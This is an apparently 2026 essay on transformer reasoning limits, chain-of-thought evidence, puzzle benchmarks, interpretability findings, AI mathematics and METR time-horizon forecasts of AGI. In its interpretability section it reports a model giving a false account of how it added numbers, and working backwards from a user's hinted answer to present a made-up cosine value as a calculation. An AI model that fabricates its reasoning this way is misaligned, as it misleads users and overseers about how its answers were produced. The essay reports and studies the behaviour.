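Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this observation into a theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They proved that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, assuming that the precision of its numbers is limited and grows with the logarithm of the input's length. TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Threshold circuits are networks of gates that each output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to levels of precision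 far beyond anything practical.

Some tasks that look sequential are in TC⁰. For example, to find out whether a lamp is on after a long series of flips, one only has to count the flips. Tracking the balls also requires taking the order of the swaps into account. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), tracking five or more objects is as hard as any other task in the complexity class NC¹, because all of them can be converted into it. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved this. If they are right, no transformer can follow swap lists of every length in a single pass, whatever its size and training.

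A transformer could still handle lists of ordinary length. It can work out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2 at the same time as that of swaps 3 and 4, and so on down the list. It can then combine those results in pairs, and repeat. Seven rounds are enough for 128 swaps and twenty for a million, so the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the list's length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal calculated that 32 layers, as in a small language model, are enough for problems of this type up to length 107, and that 80 layers are enough up to about 440,000. These figures describe what a transformer could do with ideal weights, and training may not find those weights.

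### What written steps add

Chain of thought lifts the limit. Once the model has written "3 2 1 4 5", it can read that line back and carry out only the next swap, so every new line adds another pass through all the layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the gain depends on how the chain's length grows with the input's. A chain that grows with the logarithm of the input's length adds very little. One that grows in proportion to the input's length lets a slightly modified transformer imitate any machine with a finite number of states, which includes the row of balls. If the chain can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, the transformer can in principle solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows in the same way. This is a very large class of problems, though such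 chains could need far too much computation to run in practice.

The 2022 theorem is therefore a fair objection to claims about GPT-4 when it answers immediately, but a poor one to claims about reasoning models. Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out that their assumptions don't cover a model that reads its own earlier output. Similarly, most people could follow fifty swaps with a pencil, but few could do it in their heads.

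A longer chain of thought doesn't prove that the model uses the words in it, and some researchers suspected that the words contributed little to the answer. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ceiling of a Task* with a puzzle related to the ball puzzle. It has 60 possible states, so a guess is right 1.67 percent of the time. They trained small transformers to write down the state after every step, and these solved every list, including lists of 128 steps. When they replaced the chain with filler just before the model gave its answer, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the same as guessing.

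In the same study, transformers trained to answer without writing out the intermediate states followed about 8 steps correctly with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. Models that wrote down only every second state, or fewer, did no better than guessing.

He and colleagues then tested existing reasoning models with up to 32 billion weights. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, replacing the models' chains with filler lowered their scores by 52 to 60 percentage points. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American contest for school students, it lowered the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B by 82 points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain lowered scores by at most 4.5 points, because one of the sentences usually still contained the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered scores as much as deleting the chain. So for these models and problems, most of the computation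 happens in the chain. The chain doesn't have to describe that computation accurately or even be readable, and the proofs in *Ceiling of a Task* don't assume that it does.

Another result counts against the idea that these models reason as people do. He et al. described the 60-state puzzle to Qwen3-32B in ordinary language, as an object that turns from one orientation to another, and listed the effect of every turn. With its full chain of thought, the model named the right final orientation 62 percent of the time after four turns and 29 percent after eight. A patient person could look up each turn in the list and would rarely go wrong. Qwen3-32B does well on the AIME, and almost any person who can solve AIME problems could also do this task.

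### A claimed proof that learning cannot work

The theorems about TC⁰ concern what a trained transformer can compute. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved, more broadly, that producing a human-like system by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the computation required would outgrow any feasible resources as situations become more complex. If they are right, any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

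They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in every situation and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program of limited length that responds to a situation as a person might. The standard is very low, since the program only has to beat random choice by a margin that isn't vanishingly small. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

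1. Take a source of examples, each of which is a string of bits with a yes-or-no label. Suppose that either some short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss.
2. Complexity theorists have shown that finding out which of these is true is intractable.
3. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples. If it produced a program that beat the coin toss, a perfect short program would exist, and if it didn't, none would.
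4. A fast method would therefore solve an intractable problem, so there is no such method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the third line. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof runs it on examples from any source, including sources that scramble their labels as a cipher would. Human behaviour is much more orderly. A person's chess moves, for instance, nearly always obey the rules. A method could succeed on data with this kind of structure and fail on the scrambled data, in which case the proof would not hold.

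Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out something programs already do. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, and conclude that no program can learn to label them. Programs have done so since 2012. The networks that succeeded had a design suited to images, which gave them an advantage over a blind search. Nobody knows whether some design gives a similar advantage with human thought, and Guerzhoy does not claim that one does.

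His reply succeeds, so the proof shows only that no fast method can learn some sources that look learnable, which computer scientists already knew. Even a repaired proof would have limited bearing on an intelligence explosion, because Dr. Ingenia's task is to reproduce what people do across all situations, while a system that sets off an explosion only has to be good at AI research. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player without being able to predict which moves a human would make.

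### School problems with altered details

Experiments can show how far a model's success depends on familiar wording. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), from Apple, was the most discussed experiment of this type that year. It started from GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems on which models had improved so much that the researchers suspected memorisation. They turned 100 problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. A pupil who understands a problem about Sophie's 31 toy blocks can still solve it when it is about Ravi's 46.

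Most models did a little worse on the new versions of the problems than on the originals, and their scores varied from one set of numbers to another. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The best models of the day were nearly unaffected, and GPT-4o stayed at about 95 percent.

In a harder test, the problems included a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but several models subtracted the five. Scores fell by about 17 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, about 32 for GPT-4o and more than 65 for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably imitating reasoning steps from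 their training data rather than reasoning formally.

*GSM-Symbolic* found a real drop in accuracy when irrelevant remarks were added to school maths problems, but this does not establish that language models only imitate reasoning. Pupils who have learned that every detail in a school problem usually has a purpose also make mistakes when a teacher adds a useless number, and the study had no human comparison group. Some of the added remarks could also reasonably change the answer, and newer models lose far less accuracy when those cases are left out. Of the models tested, the one trained to write long chains of thought lost the least, which is hard to explain if the models were only imitating. The paper is good evidence that the models of 2024 were easy to distract, but weak evidence about those of 2026.

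### The Tower of Hanoi

Apple's next paper on the subject, *The Illusion of Thinking* by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (June 2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made gradually harder without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so 5 discs take 31 moves and 10 discs take 1,023. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list.

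On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both collapsed. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running as a reasoning model, did well on the Tower of Hanoi up to about seven discs and got almost nothing right at ten. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models started writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models a complete solution procedure in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps, in addition to any trouble finding them.

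Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he had written with Claude Opus and credited to it as an author. He made three criticisms:

- Writing out all the moves for a large tower takes more tokens than the models were allowed. Some of their answers even stated that the list would be too long to give in full.
- When he asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, they wrote correct ones.
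- Another of Apple's puzzles, about ferrying people across a river, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve it.

The criticism of the river puzzle is correct, but it does not explain every failure, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. The point about length is only partly right. At about 10 tokens a move, the list for 10 discs takes some 10,000 tokens, well under the limit of 64,000, while the list for 13 discs would exceed it. So the limit explains the failures on the tallest towers but not the collapse at 10 discs. A model can write the program for the Tower of Hanoi from memory, because the puzzle is a standard exercise, but a person who asked for the program would still be satisfied with it.

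Small errors explain more of the collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, it will complete 1,023 moves without a mistake in only about 36 percent of attempts. At 99 percent, it will almost never do so. A small, constant error rate can therefore cause a steep fall in the share of perfect solutions as the number of moves grows. People would do no better under these rules, since few could recite a thousand moves without a mistake.

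In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated the two disputed puzzles, and their results supported each side on one puzzle. Even when the models could solve the tower a few moves at a time, which removes the problem of length, they began to fail at about eight discs. When given only river puzzles that have a solution, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

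Later that year, Meyerson and colleagues solved a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake, as they describe in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model. Their system gave the model the current position and the recipe, asked for a single move, and took several votes on each one. Much of the credit belongs to the people who split up the task. Still, the result shows that a collapse at ten discs depends on how a model is used, and that different software around the same kind of model can prevent it.

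### What happens inside the model

Puzzles show which problems a model gets right but not how it solves them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produces its answers. They trained a simplified copy of the model whose parts are easier to interpret. Each part, called a feature, becomes active for something recognisable, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer. To check a tracing, they changed a feature in the original model and observed whether the answer changed as expected.

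One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The tracing showed that features for Texas became active first and then, together with features for "capital", led to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model was therefore making a two-step inference in a single pass, without writing out the intermediate step. The tracing also showed a weaker direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a memorised association at the same time.

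The model also planned its rhymes. When it was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, features for a suitable rhyme, such as "rabbit", were active before it began the second line, and it then wrote a line ending in that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit". "Sparks" had attributed GPT-4's failed poem to writing one token at a time without planning. A model that writes this way can evidently look ahead a little, though choosing a rhyme is much easier than writing a line that also works with its words in reverse order.

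In arithmetic, however, the model used a method that hardly anyone learns. To add 36 and 59, it followed two routes in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to add and to explain addition from different training material, and nothing had forced its explanation to match its method.

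Sometimes the written steps of a solution are misleading too. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. The model could not calculate the cosine. The tracing showed that it worked backwards from the 4 to a cosine value that would give that answer, then presented this value as the result of a calculation. This doesn't contradict He and colleagues, because a model can need written steps to solve some problems and still invent them for a problem it cannot solve.

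People also misreport their own thinking. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people confidently explain their choices with reasons that did not influence those choices. So the model differs from people in how it adds, but not in giving a false explanation of its method.

The evidence from inside models is limited. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. The simplified copy may also work differently from the original in places that nobody checked. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model that answered without a long chain of thought, so we can infer little from these findings about what happens over thousands of tokens of reasoning.

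### The mathematics of 2026

GPT-4 made mistakes on sums that a ten-year-old can do. Three years later, AI systems were producing new mathematics, which is one of the hardest tests of reasoning results.

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished math problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. The hardest ones, in Tier 4, can take specialists weeks. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent and then solved the one problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

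The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first is for the original 50 problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43, which Epoch published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems. A model can sometimes find a correct answer without being able to prove it. But none of these caveats comes close to explaining a rise from 5 percent to nearly all of the problems.

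Benchmarks consist of problems that somebody has already solved, while the Erdős problems include unsolved ones. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, keeps a list of them online. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open ones. Bloom objected that it had only found solutions in published papers. His site lists a problem as "open" when he does not know of a solution. The company's claim was wrong, although finding a forgotten paper is useful.

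Real solutions followed within months. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 produced an argument for problem 728. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, then translated it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a system fails, which single successes cannot show. A team around Google DeepMind ran a system based on Google's Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom listed as open. Experts graded 200 candidate solutions and found about two-thirds fundamentally wrong. Most of the rest were correct only on a reading of the question that made it trivial. The team settled 13 problems. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, and eight were already in the literature.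 Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed open more because few people had looked at them than because they were hard.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a far larger body of work, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with an announcement titled *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The same model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, the manuscripts include a result on where the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, cannot be zero. They also include a proof of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, for one special class of shapes.

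How much to trust a manuscript depends on how it was checked. Many come with proofs in Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion almost certainly follows, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript's title. The Gemini team's experience with trivial readings shows why this is worth checking. A Lean proof also doesn't establish that a result is new or interesting. OpenAI warns that the manuscripts without formal proofs could contain errors. Human referees often need months to check one long paper, so the status of most of the 722 will stay uncertain for some time. But even if a large share of them fail, the rest would be more new mathematics than most mathematicians produce in a career.

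### Different processes, strong results

The evidence suggests that language models reason like people in some ways but not others. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out that Dallas is in Texas before naming Austin as the state's capital, much as a person would, but it added 36 and 59 in a way that a person would not. Reasoning models rely on written steps, as people rely on paper, but models that can solve contest problems can still fail to look things up in a list. *The New Associationism* (2026) calls today's AI systems "profoundly different from human minds in their training and functioning", but still proposes using them as models of how people learn, on the ground that psychology has no well-developed theory of its own.

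Transformers differ most plainly from people in how they learn. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) says that current models still cannot learn as humans do. People learn by watching and by trying things out, and they switch between the two as needed. The paper proposes an architecture that would do the same, with internal signals to control the switching. A mathematician who spends a month on a problem learns things that help with the next one, but a language model keeps such lessons only if they remain in its notes or someone trains it further.

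Judged by results, the 2023 debate over whether transformers can reason is settled for mathematics. The best systems match or outperform nearly everyone on problems with checkable answers, and they produce some original research. Anyone who still holds that transformers cannot really reason now has to say which results they will fail to achieve. Earlier predictions of failure, such as on altered school math problems and the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, have not held up well.

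Some researchers think the way models reason could still prevent an intelligence explosion. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can simulate its own workings and judge the effect of changing them. They find no evidence that current models can do this fully, and they give the models' incomplete access to their own workings, one-way processing and limited depth as possible reasons. They present this as a hypothesis. Limited depth looks like the weakest reason, because models can extend their computation by writing out intermediate steps.

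The hypothesis also requires more than AI research seems to need. The engineers who built GPT-4 could not simulate it in their heads, and they had no full account of how GPT-3.5 worked. They made a better model by trying changes and measuring the results. An AI system could work on its successor in the same way, without special insight into itself. It would need skill at choosing and running experiments, and success in mathematics is only indirect evidence of that skill. An ordinary computer can check a proof in minutes, but a new training method may have to run for weeks on thousands of chips before anyone knows whether it works.

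## Whether progress so far shows that general intelligence is near

GPT-4 showed how capable AI was in March 2023. Whether that was close to AGI also depends on how much was still missing and how fast AI was improving. Hinton projected the change of the past five years forwards, which requires a way to measure progress. Researchers have tried prediction error, the length of tasks models can complete, and an index that combines many benchmarks.

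### Scaling laws

A language model's prediction error, or loss, is the average penalty −log *p* on text from outside its training data. It falls very regularly as developers train larger networks on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / *D*<sup>0.28</sup>

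*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large both became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. Using ten times as many weights and ten times as much text would lower the loss to about 1.81, but would take about a hundred times the computation.

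Researchers call such formulas scaling laws, although they are only curves fitted to past results. They have predicted well. For example, OpenAI closely forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

The formula doesn't show what a model with a loss of 1.81 can do that a model with a loss of 1.94 can't. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. A model could lower its loss by learning more place names or by learning to follow a long argument, but following a long argument matters far more for AGI.

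An ability can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a model has to get all ten steps of a problem right. If it gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it solves 11 percent of such problems. At 90 percent per step it solves 35 percent, and at 99 percent it solves 90 percent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent leaps come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. If so, one could forecast an ability by measuring how often a model gets each step right, but nobody has a list of the steps that make up a scientist's job.

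OpenAI's report on GPT-4 includes a success and a failure of this kind of forecasting. The company predicted fairly well how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. But on a test called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 reversed that trend by getting nearly everything right.

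Since late 2024, scaling laws for training on text have also explained less of the progress. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that leading models' scores on it rose from about 5 percent to about 25 percent during 2025, largely without larger training runs. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. AGI could therefore take less computation than the scaling laws alone would imply. It could also depend on a method nobody has found yet.

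### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters most often project the time horizon, a measure that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in 2025. It is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, usually in much less time than the person.

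METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays people with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do a task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt the task six times. After more than a hundred tasks, it fits a curve to the agent's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

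Here *t* is the time a person needs, and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/*β*</sup>, according to METR (2026).

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of the series in round numbers. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

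| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours is a 180-fold increase in just under three years, or one doubling about every 4.7 months. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling every seven months since 2019 and a possible acceleration since 2024. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated the pace at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months.

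METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, but most tasks in its original set took people 8 hours or less (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the estimate for it has an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee points out that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may therefore be a statistical artefact.

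### Projecting the trend

A working month is about 167 hours, so the horizon would have to double 3.8 times from Claude Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours to reach it. At one doubling every four months from February 2026, that would take about 15 months, until May 2027. At one every seven months, it would take about 27 months, until May 2028. If the model's true horizon was 5 hours, the faster pace would take 20 months, and if it was 66 hours, it would take 5 months.

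The same goal was more than 11 doublings away from GPT-4's 4 minutes, which at the seven-month pace would have put it in late 2029. Nobody could have made this calculation in 2023, because METR had not yet measured the series, and few people would have trusted a trend to continue through 11 more doublings. The evidence is much stronger in 2026 because the projection is much shorter.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons holds up well under reanalysis. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often comes from only a few people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty and for people who failed a task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but if they double every four months, that shifts a projected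 date by only about five months. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks took people with how difficult they were for 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the AI systems, but above that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Increasing the time horizon tenfold from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it tenfold again, to 5 hours. GPT-4 and o1 are near the two ends of the 2-to-30-minute range, so their time horizons overstate the progress between them. This doesn't apply to the gains since GPT-5.

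The trend could also slow because spending on reinforcement learning can't keep growing as quickly. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers could increase this spending very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the total budget.

### Success half the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph based on 50 percent success doesn't measure reliability, and he regards unreliability as the main weakness of these systems. Few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent.

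METR replies that the 80 percent horizon has been growing at about the same rate as the 50 percent horizon. If that continues, requiring 80 percent success delays each milestone by a fixed amount of time. Opus 4.5's two horizons differ by a factor of about 11, which is 3.4 doublings, or 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon at 4 hours. From there, it would take about 22 months to reach tasks that take a working month if the horizon doubles every four months, and 38 if it doubles every seven.

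Many jobs need 99 percent reliability, but METR publishes no time horizon at that level. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. METR's formula gives Opus 4.5 a 99 percent horizon of about 7 seconds, but that extrapolates too far beyond the data to be informative. Marcus is therefore right that the horizon at high reliability is unknown, though all the measurements so far show reliability improving.

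### The compounding-error argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has a more basic objection. In talks since 2023, he has argued that a model that writes one token after another is bound to go wrong on long answers. If each step has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, then an answer of *n* steps is correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of 1 percent per step, a 500-step answer is correct only about 0.7 percent of the time.

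The arithmetic is right, but the formula applies only if no error can be undone. Suppose the model still makes a mistake at 1 percent of its steps but corrects 95 percent of them. Then only 0.05 percent of steps leave a lasting error, and a 500-step task succeeds 78 percent of the time. Programmers work this way too, using error messages to fix code that fails.

In March 2025, LeCun's argument described AI agents fairly well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in the length of tasks agents can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, both of which LeCun's argument treats as fixed.

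The formula also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake is equally likely at any step of any task. METR's results for GPT-5 contradict this. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, near its 50 percent horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If each attempt were like a coin toss, only about 3 percent of tasks would have the same result six times in a row. GPT-5 could evidently do some tasks and not others, and the number of steps only partly explains why.

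Independent errors would also fix the ratio between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons. Claude Opus 4.5, with an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, would then have a 50 percent horizon of 84 minutes, but METR estimated 289 minutes. That estimate predates a March 2026 correction to METR's curve fitting, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, this result and the million-move Tower of Hanoi largely refute the claim that writing token by token makes long tasks impossible. Uncorrected errors do accumulate, and agents are still worse at noticing a bad plan than at noticing code that crashes.

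### The capabilities index

Time horizon estimates come almost entirely from software tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark that together account for all the scores, which lets Epoch compare models that took different tests. GPT-4 scores about 126, o1 about 142, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167.

The top score has lately risen by about 14 points a year. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, so the two measures agree. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both include a lot of programming.

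The companies' internal figures are higher. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (interval 1.5 to 2.8).

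*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature everywhere on the scale, but a rise from 140 to 150 on the index need not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 150 to 160. The shape of the line on the graph therefore doesn't prove that progress is steady or accelerating. The objection is correct, and it applies equally to claims of a plateau. It is less of a problem for time horizons because an hour of work has a meaning outside the graph, though Fithian's result shows that increasing the time horizon by the same factor isn't always equally hard.

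Epoch AI also found that progress had sped up on three measures weighted towards programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get no external tools. Since reinforcement learning works best where programs can check the answers, Epoch cautions that other kinds of work may not have seen the same speed-up.

### From tests to work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are too artificial to support any forecast. A program scores every task, the agent never has to deal with anyone else, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. He also objects that the human completion times come from a very small, unrepresentative group. METR acknowledges most of the differences between its tasks and real work, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

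METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons outside software were also growing exponentially in most areas, but from very different levels. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

Companies have since published results from real work. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from the benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers are new to each task, while an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the projections three or four times too long. Naam adds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks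 would suggest.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March and 46 percent in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, they went from 13 to 35 percent. The October agents therefore did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had done on tasks half as long. At that modest success rate, the length of task that agents could complete more than doubled in seven months. However, OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

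Language models do worst on work that needs judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index.

METR reached a similar conclusion in its latest results, published in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly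 below the bar" a year earlier.

### Learning on the job

METR's comparison with newcomers also leaves out continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills while working, which language models still lack. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025) that this limits models more than any lack of intelligence does. He compared teaching a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has never played one. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that AGI was about a decade away, partly because models lack continual learning.

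A model's notes can preserve facts well but skills poorly. Changing the weights would be closer to how people learn, but a network that trains on new material tends to lose older knowledge. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) found that when they taught a model new facts in the ordinary way, its score on a set of older questions fell by 89 percent. When they changed only the few memory entries that the new facts used most, the model learned as much and its score fell by only 11 percent. However, learning facts is easier than learning skills, and nobody has shown that the method works over months of varied tasks.

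Long projects show the effect of the gap. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task volunteers had competed on for two years. METR estimated the largest budget at which an agent achieves more than people would for the same money. The results ranged from zero to about $3,300. Agents do well at first but fall behind as the budget grows and the problem gets harder. However, they started from a highly optimised program, which made further gains difficult for anyone.

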